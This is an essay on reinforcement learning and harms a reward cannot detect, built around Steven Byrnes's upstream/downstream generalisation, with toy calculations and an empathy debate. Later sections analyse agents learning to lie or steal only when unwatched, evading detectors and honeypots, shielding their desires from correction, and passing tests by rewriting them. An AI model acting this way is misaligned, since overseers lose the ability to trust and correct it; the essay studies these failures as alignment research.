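# Harms a reward function cannot detect, and how an agent could keep avoiding them

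## Rewards, learned values and harms the reward cannot sense

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward, which is positive when things go well by some fixed standard and negative when they go badly. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, and some neuroscientists describe part of the brain's learning in the same terms. Many harms come in versions that the standard can't detect, so the reward doesn't penalise them. An agent may still avoid those versions for a while because they resemble the ones that brought a penalty. According to one recent argument, whether the avoidance lasts depends on which part of the agent responds to the resemblance.

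Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, makes this argument in *Social drives 1* (2025) with the example of a spider. In situation X, an animal has a big spider in its field of view. In situation Y, it has good reason to believe that a big spider is nearby but can't see it. Both are bad for the animal's chances of surviving and leaving offspring, so an ideal reward would penalise both. Evolution can build in a penalty for X because the brain has a mostly innate visual system, the superior colliculus, separate from the visual cortex. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic essay in Asterisk on Byrnes's theory of the brain, describes how this system detects hardwired cues for motion, faces and threats. No such circuit can detect Y, because the spider is out of sight. Y is linked to X only by meaning, because the two situations involve many of the same concepts and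 associations.

### Reward, world model, value

A reward function is the rule that turns what is going on into a reward. Byrnes uses "reward" for a signal inside the agent, so cheese is not a reward, though eating it triggers reward signals in a hungry mouse. In an AI program, the reward function is code that the programmers can write however they like. If it always returned zero, Byrnes remarks in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), even a strong game-playing program such as MuZero would produce random outputs forever. The ground-truth reward is the part of the reward that fixed rules compute from what the system can directly sense or check. In the spider case, X triggers it and Y does not.

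The world model is the agent's learned representation of its surroundings, including things it does not currently sense. When a spider crawls behind a cupboard, an animal that was watching can no longer see it, but the animal's world model still contains the spider. The animal represents Y only in this model.

The third component is the value function, a learned estimate of future reward. An agent needs one because the reward arrives after the event, too late to help it choose between plans. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses a highly addictive drug for fear of addiction. Taking the drug would produce plenty of reward, but the person's value function rates the plan as bad, so the person doesn't take it.

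The value function learns by a simple rule: move the estimate some way towards the reward received. For a situation *s* that ends as soon as the reward *r* arrives,

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r − V(s)]

where V(s) is the current estimate and α, the learning rate, is a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a visible spider brings a reward of −10, that α is 0.5, and that the animal starts with no opinion about spiders, so V(X) = 0. The first sighting moves the estimate to −5, the second to −7.5 and the third to −8.75. After *n* sightings it stands at −10 · (1 − 0.5ⁿ), which closes in on −10.

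Most situations lead to others, and the usual method, temporal-difference learning, accounts for this by replacing *r* in the rule with r + γ · V(s′), where s′ is the next situation and γ is a discount a little below 1. Situations that regularly come before a penalty then acquire bad values too. If opening the shed door is regularly followed by the sight of a spider, the door acquires a bad value, although nothing about a door triggers the ground-truth reward. With γ at 0.9 and V(X) at −8.75, the door's estimate moves towards −7.875.

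The spider case is therefore a problem mainly when, in the animal's own experience, a hidden spider is generally followed by neither a sighting nor a bite. If the spider usually walks into view a minute later, Y inherits part of the penalty for X, as the door does, and the learner has little difficulty.

### Two places where resemblance can act

Practical value functions share parameters between situations, so learning about X can also change V(Y). With a separate entry for every situation, V(Y) would stay at zero however many spiders came into view. A very small value function with shared parameters might add up a weight for each concept active in the world model. X activates "spider" and "in view", Y activates "spider" and "out of view", and the learning rule splits every correction equally between the active weights. After three sightings, the weights for "spider" and "in view" are each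 −4.375. Y also activates "spider", so V(Y) is now −4.375, and the animal avoids hidden spiders even though it has never received a penalty for one.

Byrnes calls this generalisation downstream of the reward. His picture puts the parts of the agent on one path:

senses → world model → reward → value function

Downstream generalisation happens in the last part, after the reward is computed. In upstream generalisation, the spread from X to Y happens earlier, between the world model and the reward. Something in the agent responds to the likeness between a remembered spider and a visible one, and this response enters the reward, so that Y brings a reward of, say, −6. The value function then learns about Y from an actual reward signal, as it did about X. To tell the two kinds apart, one can check the reward when Y occurs. If it is zero, any aversion the agent shows to Y is downstream.

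The path is a simplification. A fixed detector for X takes its input directly from the senses, not from the world model. The value function takes input from the world model as well as learning from the reward; otherwise the aversion could not have transferred through the concept "spider". But these details don't change the ordering that matters for the argument, in which the likeness either affects the reward or doesn't.

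With upstream generalisation, an agent can receive a reward merely by thinking, which Byrnes considers familiar in human life but rare in AI research. For example, someone important says something confusing to you, and an hour later you realise it was a compliment and feel pleased, without any new sensory input. Byrnes attributes this to learned predictors that feed the brain's reward function, and he claims that they maintain an aversion to Y where a purely downstream aversion would fade.

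He coined the terms recently. *Social drives 1* (November 2025) presents the idea under the heading of generalisation "upstream of reward signals". *Reward Function Design* (December 2025) repeats the passage and lists "upstream vs downstream generalization" among the "terms I made up". The structure has precedents under other names. For instance, *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models a learner that trains an internal source of reward on a caregiver's feedback and uses it when the caregiver is away.

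### How a harm escapes the reward

The hidden spider goes undetected because it is out of range of the senses, which is the most obvious reason for a harm to be missed. Byrnes gives a more extreme example in *Reward Function Design*. An all-powerful being offers you a button that would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens, so far away that no signal from them could ever reach you. If you press it, your spouse gets a small bubble tea, and nobody will ever find out. Nearly everyone would refuse. An animal can at least turn round and look for the spider, but no detector that works on direct sensory input could ever register what happens to the aliens. Byrnes thinks people would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering triggers a negative reward, as real as the one from a stubbed toe. He adds that these aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so they would probably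 not set off the brain's innate detectors for people even if they were in the room.

That detail belongs to a different problem, which better senses would not solve. Some harms can be seen or heard, but the agent can recognize them only with concepts it learns later. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, first published in 2022, Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics which implies that she thinks he is stupid. He hears the remark, but it hurts because of a pattern of activity in his cortex that combines concepts of Rita, of politics and of what people imply without saying, all of which he learned during his lifetime. The difficulty is explaining how that pattern comes to trigger an innate wish to be liked. The genome can't wire the right neurons to the right circuit, because no one can tell before birth which neurons they will be. Saying that the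 brain learns the connection doesn't solve the problem, because something would still have to produce a learning signal when Rita is being insulting. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, after an older question in cognitive science about how abstract symbols come to refer to things in the world. His May 2026 preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, offers what its subtitle calls a sketch of an answer.

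How hard the problem is for brains depends on a disputed premise. According to Byrnes, more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, starts without useful content and learns from scratch, while a much smaller "Steering Subsystem", centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the hardwired drives. He acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would probably reject this. If evolution does supply the cortex with ready-made concepts at predictable places, a fixed circuit can connect to them and detect more harms. Even Asterisk's enthusiastic essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details". The machine version of the problem does not depend on the neuroscience. A programmer who writes a reward function before training cannot connect it to a concept the network has not yet formed, and may not be able to find that concept afterwards either.

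An agent can also make a harm undetectable by concealing it. If an agent sometimes lies to its supervisors and is penalised whenever they notice, then "negative reward for lying" and "negative reward for getting caught lying" are the same sequence of numbers, as Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, and not on what the agent is thinking. Under such a reward, the rule "don't lie when someone will notice" fits the agent's experience better than "don't lie", because some lies went unpunished. Byrnes argues that learners handle such exceptions easily, so the agent may not settle on "don't lie" just because it is simpler. For example, a value function can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

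I would not want this reason folded into the other two: 

spiders don't get harder to see as the animal learns, but lies do get harder to catch as the liar improves. A supervisor who adds detectors moves some lies from Y back to X, and also gives the agent practice at evading detectors. How far this applies to present systems is a separate matter. Byrnes directs the argument at agents whose competence comes mostly from reinforcement learning, and he regards today's language models as a profoundly different class of algorithm, with abilities that come overwhelmingly from imitating human text.

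### Two neighbouring problems

In specification gaming, the reward favours the wrong behaviour. For example, a program that earns points for passing software tests might replace the tests with a line that always returns "true". An undetected harm, by contrast, neither raises nor lowers the reward by itself. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be correct, but the agent has learned a goal that departs from it in new circumstances.

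These categories overlap. A lie that nobody notices and that earns reward is both an undetected harm and specification gaming. The animal that avoids hidden spiders because of the shared "spider" weight has, strictly speaking, a value function that departs from its reward, though in this case the departure is welcome.

The comparison with goal misgeneralisation is useful mainly for what it implies about remedies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When it was then placed at random, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging obstacles competently. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This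 worked because the reward for reaching the coin is 10 wherever the coin is, so a little varied experience teaches the agent the difference between "reach the coin" and "go right". The same fix would not work for a hidden spider, because the reward is zero wherever the spider hides, and with more experience of Y the update rule only moves V(Y) towards zero.

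## Why avoidance that rests on resemblance fades

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes claims that the aversion to hidden spiders an agent picks up through the shared concept "spider" helps only for a while, because the agent keeps encountering them without a penalty. He argues this in words, but a learner small enough to work out by hand gives the same result and makes it easier to see when the result would not hold.

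### A learner with three weights

Suppose the value function has one weight for the features that X and Y share ("spider"), one for what is peculiar to X ("in view") and one for what is peculiar to Y ("out of view"). The value of a situation is the sum of its active weights:

V(X) = w_shared + w_X

V(Y) = w_shared + w_Y

Visiting X gives a reward of −1, and visiting Y gives a reward of 0. After each visit, every active weight changes by the learning rate, 0.1, times the error r − V (the reward minus the estimate). Two weights are active at a time, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the reward.

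If all the weights start at zero and the agent meets only X, the shared weight and the X weight receive identical corrections, so each ends up at −0.5, half the penalty. The Y weight stays at zero, so V(Y) is −0.5, and the agent is half as averse to a hidden spider as to a visible one.

Then the agent meets Y. It expected −0.5 and received 0, so the learning rule raises V(Y) to −0.4, and on the next visit to −0.32. Each visit multiplies the estimate by 0.8, so after ten visits it is only about −0.05. Psychologists call a similar decline in learned fear "extinction". Half of every correction goes to the shared weight, so the visits to Y also weaken the aversion to X, from −1 to about −0.78. Further sightings restore it. If visits to X and Y keep alternating, the weights converge to values that make both estimates correct.

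| Experience so far | Shared weight | X weight | Y weight | V(X) | V(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many visits to X only | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Then ten visits to Y | −0.277 | −0.5 | 0.223 | −0.777 | −0.054 |
| Then long mixed experience | −1/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |

Many sets of weights would produce the values in the last row. The agent arrives at this set because every correction changes the shared weight, so that weight always equals the sum of the other two. With V(X) at −1 and V(Y) at 0, only −1/3, −2/3 and 1/3 satisfy that condition. The weight on "spider" is still a third of the penalty, and the weight on "out of view" is now positive and exactly cancels it.

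When X and Y resemble each other more closely, V(Y) shrinks more slowly but still ends at zero. Suppose they share nine features instead of one, and the learning rate is cut to 0.02 so that the estimate still moves a fifth of the way to its target per visit. V(Y) then starts at −0.9. With alternating visits, it takes about a hundred visits to each situation for V(Y) to shrink to −0.05, compared with sixteen when they share one feature.

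Byrnes points out an absurd consequence: "you see the spider, then close your eyes, and now you feel better". In the three-weight learner, the agent moves from a situation worth −1 to one worth 0 when it shuts its eyes, and it would gain no more if the spider left the room.

### What the result assumes

The derivation depends on four assumptions: the agent keeps learning, it can tell X from Y, it encounters Y, and Y doesn't lead to harm that the reward detects.

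If learning stopped after the training on X, V(Y) would stay at −0.5. Developers who train a system and then run it with fixed weights would get this lasting aversion without extra work, unless the system met Y so often during training that the aversion faded. Byrnes doesn't think human desires work this way. He allows that brains do some permanent learning in a limited period, as in filial imprinting, where a young animal forms a lasting attachment to a parent. But he holds that rewards keep changing what people want well into adulthood. Someone who finds an activity they used to like completely miserable and embarrassing might try it once more, but probably not ten more times. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he distinguishes learning what to want from learning about the world. Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes a person's beliefs but not their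 desires. Byrnes considers a remedy based on this distinction, since an engineer could in principle stop the updates to a system's desires while it continued to learn about the world.

The three-weight learner can easily tell X from Y because each situation has its own weight. Without those two weights, the shared weight is updated towards −1 after X and towards 0 after Y, so it hovers around minus the proportion of visits that are to X. If half the visits are to X, both situations get a value of about −0.5. The agent stays wary of hidden spiders but is no longer wary enough of visible ones. Few capable agents would have this limitation. X and Y usually call for different predictions and actions, so a good world model would distinguish them, and the value function could use the same distinction.

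The assumption that the agent meets Y is less secure, because an agent that avoids Y never finds out that Y goes unpunished. Suppose the hidden spider is in a shed that also contains something worth 0.2 to the animal. With V(Y) at −0.5, going in looks like a net loss of 0.3, so the animal stays out. It then receives no reward that could correct the estimate, so it stays out the next time too. Psychologists have studied such persistent avoidance in the laboratory, but in this learner it is fragile. If the animal enters the shed by accident one time in twenty, then after about a hundred occasions it will have been inside five times, V(Y) will have risen to about −0.16, and the shed will look worth entering. The animal will then go in deliberately and soon unlearn its remaining aversion.

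An agent that understands its own learning can stay away on purpose. Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" and gives the example that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. The same foresight would let an AI system protect its desires, both those its programmers like and those they would want to correct.

The aversion to Y can weaken even if the agent never visits Y, because toy spiders, pictures of spiders and conversations about spiders all activate the shared weight without bringing a penalty. If the agent regularly meets X and one such harmless relative, the shared weight settles at −1/3, and V(Y) shrinks to the same value. With eight kinds of harmless relative, V(Y) shrinks to −0.1. An animal also can't stay out of Y if the spider crawls behind the cupboard by itself.

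In the remaining case, Y does lead to detectable harm. If Y leads to X with probability *p* and otherwise to nothing, temporal-difference learning moves V(Y) towards γ · p · V(X), which here is −γp. If γ is 0.9 and the spider reappears nine times in ten, V(Y) settles at −0.81, and the agent needs no further help. If the spider reappears only one time in twenty, V(Y) settles at −0.045, and the agent would enter the shed for almost any gain. Delay brings V(Y) even closer to zero, since each extra step multiplies it by γ again. If the spider takes ten steps to reappear instead of one, V(Y) shrinks to less than two-fifths of its size.

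Whether −0.045 is too small depends on the harm. If a hidden spider does damage only by coming out, then −γp is the correct estimate, and an animal would lose nothing by ignoring a spider that never came out. The estimate is too small if Y is bad in itself, for instance because it harms someone the agent will never see. It is also too small if the harm is too severe to learn from, as when an animal dies of its first bite.

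### The dispute over empathy

Byrnes made much the same argument a year earlier in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), where X was something happening to oneself and Y was the same thing happening to somebody else. He was replying to Beren Millidge, who had proposed in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that caring about others needs no specially evolved mechanism.

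In Millidge's theory, an animal has to learn to predict reward from the state of its world model, because it can't experience the reward for every possible situation. A good world model will represent an action or a feeling in much the same way for oneself and for others, because separate copies of every concept would need at least twice the storage and data. My pain and your pain therefore get similar representations, so a predictor that has learned to rate mine as bad will rate yours as somewhat bad too. Millidge's "learnt reward model" corresponds roughly to the value function, so this part of his theory is about downstream generalisation. The theory predicts more empathy towards creatures more like oneself, and he cites evidence that people empathise more with more closely related species. He also cites rats that won't pull a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock.

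A comment on Millidge's essay uses chocolate to illustrate the problem. If an animal is rewarded for eating chocolate, seeing someone else eat it may at first lead the animal's predictor to expect a reward. None arrives, and each such error trains the predictor to stop expecting one. But adults do feel for other people, so we still need to explain why this correction fails.

*Against empathy-by-default* makes the same point with tofu and feta. They look alike and you can pick up either with a fork, but an adult's opinion of tofu has no direct effect on their opinion of feta. Byrnes explains that the world model first has to separate the two foods because they have different consequences. The value function then receives good tastes from one and bad tastes from the other, and learns a boundary between them. He argues that the same process separates "me eating tofu" from "my friend Ahmed eating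 tofu", since only the first involves any taste or relieves any hunger.

He grants some spillover at the start. A child who likes tofu may feel good about the first feta she sees, until she takes a bite or someone tells her it is a different food. A baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. But he says the motivational effect "doesn't even last five minutes".

That last claim is stronger than the argument supports. The three-weight learner loses its aversion over a number of visits, at a speed that depends on the learning rate and on how often Y comes up. The comparison with feta also makes Byrnes's case look stronger than it is, because a bite of feta has a strong taste that replaces the old estimate. On his account, another person's pain corrects the estimate only through the absence of a reward.

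In the comments, Byrnes gives a reason why a learner might learn slowly from such absences. He is discussing why people cringe when they see someone else take a punch in the stomach. If a flash in the corner of your eye has a 2% chance of preceding a blow, it is right to tense up every time, because fifty needless flinches do less harm than one unguarded blow. He presumes that the brain therefore updates only very weakly on false alarms. Suppose a blow counts as −1 and a learner adjusts fifty times as strongly after a blow as after a false alarm. The value of the flash would then settle at about −0.5 instead of −0.02, so weak updating can turn a small risk into a strong aversion. But the value of something that never leads to a blow still goes to zero, only later. Byrnes doesn't extend the point to motivation in general. He thinks the brain devotes something like 10,000 times more neurons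 to judging whether a thought is good or bad than to judging whether to cringe, so the first judgement should pick up finer distinctions.

In replies to commenters, Millidge concedes that people lose much of their empathy with experience and become desensitised to intense scenes they see often. Where the response to someone else's pain lasts, he suggests that the brain detects it and then supplies a real reward, which is positive or negative depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. That puts the generalisation upstream of the reward, so the two authors hardly differ on this point. Millidge also accepts that strong optimisation would remove the original effect, but he values it as a first signal that designers could strengthen.

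The two sides still disagree about which of people's lasting sympathies need a special mechanism, and their examples don't settle the question. Someone who saw punches every day might stop cringing because the prediction kept failing, or because they had learned to direct their attention elsewhere. Millidge favours the first explanation, arguing that the second would lead people to seek out other people's pleasures, which they don't reliably do. The rats are harder to explain by spillover alone. Another commenter observes that a flinch might survive because it does little harm, but giving up food is a real loss, so learning ought to remove the habit. Either the rats have some built-in source of reward for sparing others, or they learn something about their own prospects from the other rat's distress.

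A commenter on Byrnes's post develops the second possibility, arguing that in a very social species whose young can't look after themselves, the well-being of others predicts one's own. For example, a baby that smiles at someone is more likely to get fed. Being nice keeps bringing good outcomes in almost every environment, so a learner that expects them is right, and nothing corrects the expectation. In the notation above, Y often leads to a detectable reward, *p* is high, and ordinary learning keeps the value high.

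Byrnes answers that people drop childhood lessons as soon as the incentives change. When he was under age, driving a car was illegal, dangerous and taboo, but once he was old enough he drove without hesitation. By the same logic, children should stop caring about their parents' happiness once they are financially independent, and adolescents are known for stopping sooner. A child who calls two people "mom and dad" also doesn't start calling everyone that, so Byrnes sees no reason why being nice to parents should turn into being nice to everybody. The commenter replies that he never meant a permanent habit. He argues that people keep predicting, correctly, that kindness will benefit them, and that where it doesn't, as in an abusive childhood, they often learn antisocial behaviour instead.

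The commenter's account seems correct but incomplete. It probably explains a fair amount of ordinary decency, but an aversion that depends on *p* lasts only while *p* stays high. When *p* is low, the aversion gives no reason to refuse the bubble tea if getting it would kill a planet of distant aliens, or to be honest with someone who couldn't discover a lie.

### Punishing theft and punishing getting caught

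Unlike the hidden spider, which offers the animal nothing, undetected wrongdoing usually brings a gain. When it does, the value of Y rises above zero.

Byrnes worked through this case in *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?* (February 2025) and condensed it five months later into *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*. As with lying, supervisors penalize only the thefts they notice. Those penalties fit "don't steal unless you can get away with it" better than "don't steal", so Byrnes expects the agent to learn the first rule.

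Suppose a theft brings 0.2 if nobody notices and −1 if the supervisor does, and let *d* be the chance of detection. The expected reward is

(1 − d) · 0.2 − d · 1 = 0.2 − 1.2d

which is positive whenever *d* is below 1/6. A supervisor who catches a tenth of thefts leaves the agent an average profit of 0.08 per theft. Not stealing earns 0, so a learner that improves its reward will move towards theft. A heavier penalty lowers the threshold without abolishing it. For a gain *g* and a penalty *P*, theft pays below g / (g + P), so raising the penalty from 1 to 10 brings the threshold down from 1/6 to about 1/51.

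These calculations assume that the agent can't tell when the supervisor is watching. If it can, an average loss from theft is no longer enough to prevent it. If the supervisor watches half the time and catches every theft during those periods, an agent that steals whether or not it is watched loses 0.4 per theft on average and soon stops, but one that steals only when unwatched gains 0.2 each time.

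Resemblance helps at first here too. If X is theft under supervision and Y is theft without it, training the three-weight learner on X alone starts V(Y) at −0.5, so the agent is reluctant to steal even when nobody is there. Each undetected theft then moves V(Y) a fifth of the way towards 0.2, and after six of them it is positive. The agent then no longer learns about Y only by accident. An agent that avoids a shed learns nothing more about it, but one that expects to profit from theft looks for chances to steal, and each success confirms its estimate.

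Byrnes argues that a reluctant agent could come to commit the first six because it can learn to follow rules only by sometimes breaking them, and every supervisor misses some breaches, including subtle borderline ones. Failing to mention something barely worth mentioning can gradually lead to being hard to follow, and then to covering one's tracks. Byrnes toned this argument down after criticism in the comments, and he now concedes that capable AI assistants helping with supervision might keep an agent from sliding very far.

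A supervisor might also set honeypots, which are staged opportunities to steal while someone secretly watches. Byrnes recommends them as a check on the system but doubts that they change what it wants. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished each time. If a riot then leaves the guards dead and the gates open, with a bus waiting to take everyone abroad, we would expect him to leave. The punishments taught him which attempts fail but left him wanting to escape, just as someone who buys a bad scone learns that this scone was bad but still likes good ones.

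A trap raises the agent's estimate of *d* for occasions that look unwatched. If more than a sixth of those occasions are traps, stealing on them is no longer worthwhile. The agent may then behave well for as long as it can't tell traps from real opportunities, but its estimate of the value of a truly unwatched theft has not changed. The prison comparison assumes part of the conclusion, since the prisoner wanted his freedom before anyone punished him. An agent that had never gained from an undetected theft would not already want to steal, unless that desire came from elsewhere in its training.

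One critic in the comments objects that the overseers don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent in training can't systematically exploit them. He also complains that Byrnes treats the hostile system as having flawless abilities and the helpful ones as always having weaknesses. The threshold supports his first point, since catching one theft in five is enough with these payoffs. But the overseers must reach that rate on every kind of occasion the agent can recognise, which is much harder than reaching it on average. Byrnes responds by narrowing his claim to what the agent would do if it were confident of escaping notice, and he leaves open whether it ever will be. Similarly, a child who gets a thrill from climbing frames may sincerely want to go to outer space, and that desire is very hard to remove even though he can easily be stopped from going.

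Another commenter asks whether the argument also applies to an imperfect reward that inspects the agent's thoughts. An agent could learn to evade the inspection, so "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" would fit that reward too. Byrnes partly agrees, and says that at least some rewards of that kind lead to the same problem.

People are the obvious counterexample, since many stay honest when nobody is looking. Byrnes is unsure how much can be concluded from this. In a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he presents the question as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes feels tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. He imagines this because discovery is at least slightly plausible. An AI system far more capable than its overseers could plan lies for which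 discovery was not plausible at all, and then nothing would stop it from lying. The optimist answers that Byrnes dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't much mind, but hardly minds annoying someone by disagreeing in public when he is confident that he is right, so his honesty can't be mainly a fear of disapproval. The optimist's explanation is that Byrnes takes pride in being honest, and lying would damage that pride even if nobody found out.

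The pessimist describes an aversion that survives on a small *p*, perhaps enlarged by weak updating on false alarms, while the optimist describes a penalty that comes at the time of the act, even when nobody is watching. Byrnes agrees with the optimist that some motives survive an extreme imbalance of power, though only "in a certain kind of setup". His evidence is his own introspection, and he describes himself as more neurotic than most. But if he is right about himself, the reward for an undetected lie is not zero in his case, and repeated lying would not teach him that it is harmless.

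## How a learned predictor before the reward could keep avoidance going

An aversion can persist despite experience if something keeps producing a penalty in situations that the ground-truth reward misses. Byrnes proposes that this penalty comes from a learning circuit he calls a short-term predictor. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he uses it to explain the fear of spiders and then, with further ingredients, compassion. The circuit sits upstream of the reward, but whether the aversion lasts depends more on when the circuit learns than on where it sits.

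### From a sighting to a penalty for a thought

The process starts with the innate spider detector, which responds to fairly simple patterns of blobs and movement. As a result, it also responds to centipedes and harmless spiders, and it misses an odd-looking venomous spider that keeps still.

When the detector fires, the animal turns its eyes, head, body and attention towards the spider. To show why this shift in attention matters, Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of their view. If the daydream continued, the fright would arrive while the world model was still representing Taylor Swift, and the person would learn to associate it with her. Involuntary attention ends the daydream and forces the next thought to be about what the eyes see, so "spider" is the active concept when the learning happens.

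The short-term predictor does this learning. Its input, which Byrnes calls the context, is the current activity of the world model. Its output is a prediction of how strongly the brainstem will react perhaps 0.3 seconds later. The brainstem's actual reaction then serves as the correct answer, and the predictor adjusts to reduce the error, as in any supervised learning. The predictor receives many signals and picks out the ones that tend to come before the reaction, so the genome doesn't need to specify which neurons will represent "spider".

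The predictor's output also has an effect of its own, which Byrnes explains using digestion as an example in *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (last revised in 2024), a chapter of his introductory series. Most of the time, the brainstem is in "defer-to-predictor mode" and makes the amount of digestive enzymes that the predictor's output indicates. If the animal is already eating and has too few enzymes, a fixed circuit takes over and increases production, regardless of the predictor. Byrnes calls this "override mode" and compares it to a sporadic injection of ground truth.

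For spiders, the detector provides the overrides. If someone tells you there's a spider behind you, the detector doesn't fire, but the concept of a spider is active, so the predictor responds and the brainstem produces much the same jittery reaction as if you could see it. That reaction then has to enter the reward, a step Byrnes treats only briefly. He describes the spider reaction as including physiological arousal and aversiveness, and remarks that very high arousal can make a situation feel bad by itself. If the reaction does enter the reward, Y brings a real negative reward that the value function can learn from.

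### Why position is not enough

Suppose the predictor has the same three weights as the learner that gradually lost its aversion, and let P be its output. Training on visible spiders takes P(X) to −1 and leaves P(Y) at −0.5. If the reward is −1 when the detector fires and P when it doesn't, Y brings a reward of −0.5 instead of 0.

If the predictor keeps learning at Y, with no signal from the detector counted as a correct answer of 0, moving the generalisation upstream delays the loss of avoidance but does not prevent it. Each visit multiplies P(Y) by 0.8, so after ten visits it is about −0.05, the same as the value function without a predictor upstream. V(Y) approaches 0 more slowly because the reward it learns from is itself shrinking. It is about −0.19 after ten visits and −0.03 after twenty.

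Byrnes adds a learning rate that varies with the situation. The predictor's output still feeds into the reward at Y, but its weights don't change there. P(Y) therefore stays at −0.5, and each visit moves V(Y) a fifth of the way towards −0.5, whatever its starting point. Even an animal that had lost its fear of hidden spiders would regain it. Absurdly, the animal would still feel somewhat better with its eyes shut, since −0.5 is better than −1. With nine shared features instead of one, P(Y) would be −0.9, so shutting its eyes would make little difference.

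Byrnes rates his confidence in the different parts of the theory. The detector and the predictor are "rock-solid" in his mind, but he feels only "pretty good" about the part on attention and learning rates, which is the part that makes the aversion last. He also allows that when people imagine or remember things, learning in their world model may be merely close to zero. If the same were true of the predictor, the gate would leak. With a learning rate of 0.001 at Y instead of 0.1, each visit multiplies P(Y) by 0.998:

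| Learning rate at Y | P(Y) after 3 visits | P(Y) after 350 visits | P(Y) after 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no gate) | −0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 (leaky gate) | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.07 |
| 0 (closed gate) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

An animal that came across one hidden spider a day would take about 350 visits, or most of a year, to lose half its fear. If it also saw real spiders often, they would keep restoring the shared weight, and losing half would take about 460 visits, but the fear would still fade eventually. A leak of this size might not matter to an animal with a short life, but a program that meets Y thousands of times an hour would need a much tighter gate.

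How the brain would turn the learning down is an open question. Byrnes says he doesn't know, but suggests that the brainstem might set the error signal to zero or send a separate signal for the learning rate, perhaps using acetylcholine. Or the cortex's representations might be less active when they are further removed from the senses. This last possibility would slow the learning without stopping it, and would also make the prediction at Y weaker from the start. If the features at Y were only a tenth as active as those at X, P(Y) would start at −0.05 and would still halve in about 350 visits.

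The gate may be able to keep avoidance going without an upstream predictor, since a value function that stopped learning at Y would also keep its −0.5. Byrnes notes the similarity in *Reward Function Design*, where he describes upstream generalisation as "more-or-less a way to under-sculpt desires". Sculpting here means adjusting desires to fit the reward.

The difference shows up when Y has other consequences. Suppose the hidden spider is in a shed that also contains something worth 0.2. A value function that is frozen whenever a hidden spider is present can't learn about what else is in the shed. With a gated predictor upstream and the two rewards added together, the value function keeps learning and settles at −0.3. If the shed contained something worth 0.9, it would settle at 0.4 and the animal would go in despite the spider, so the aversion can be outweighed and is not a prohibition.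 An upstream predictor therefore lets the agent protect one part of the reward from unlearning while it keeps learning about everything else.

### Looking and finding nothing

Closing the gate at Y requires something that can tell when to close it. The detector may not fire because there is no spider, or because there is one that the animal can't see. The predictor should learn from the missing signal only when there is no spider.

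The chapter on long-term predictors distinguishes a reward of zero from a reward of "null", meaning no information. The Go program AlphaGo received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of each game. Every earlier move can be described as having a reward of zero or no reward at all, and in Go the choice makes no difference. It matters for the spider predictor, because the detector's silence corrects the fear if it counts as zero but leaves the fear unchanged if it counts as null.

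That chapter also gives one way for silence to count as null. In defer-to-predictor mode, the predictor's output determines the reaction, and the predictor then learns from that reaction as the correct answer. So while the context stays the same, the error is zero and the predictor doesn't change, however long that lasts. If the context changes without an override, the new output becomes the correct answer for the old context. Byrnes considers this desirable, because an animal that has just learned something relevant should update its earlier expectation. For example, an animal that sees the spider leave should stop being afraid. But an animal whose thoughts drift from the hidden spider to its next meal also goes from an output of −0.5 to 0, and the predictor would update in the same way.

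The model has another leak, this one deliberate. If the brainstem has been producing enzymes for a long time and no food has arrived, a fixed circuit makes it stop, and the predictor learns from that override. Byrnes uses the same rule to explain a story told by the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a twelve-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about fifteen minutes, then the fear suddenly vanished and did not return. Byrnes thinks the brainstem eventually shut off an alarm that nothing had confirmed. He admits that this is "speculation piled on top of speculation", though he believes it is right. If so, an animal that sat long enough in a room with a hidden spider would lose its fear in the same way, even if the spider was still there.

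The later essay on social instincts uses a different rule, which doesn't depend on the context staying the same. The predictor learns only while the animal is paying attention to what it sees. When the animal is imagining or remembering something, the predictor's output still has its usual effect, but its learning rate is zero. This rule handles the daydreamer and the person who shuts their eyes. Two harder cases are a harmless drawing of a spider and a room where the animal knows a spider is hiding.

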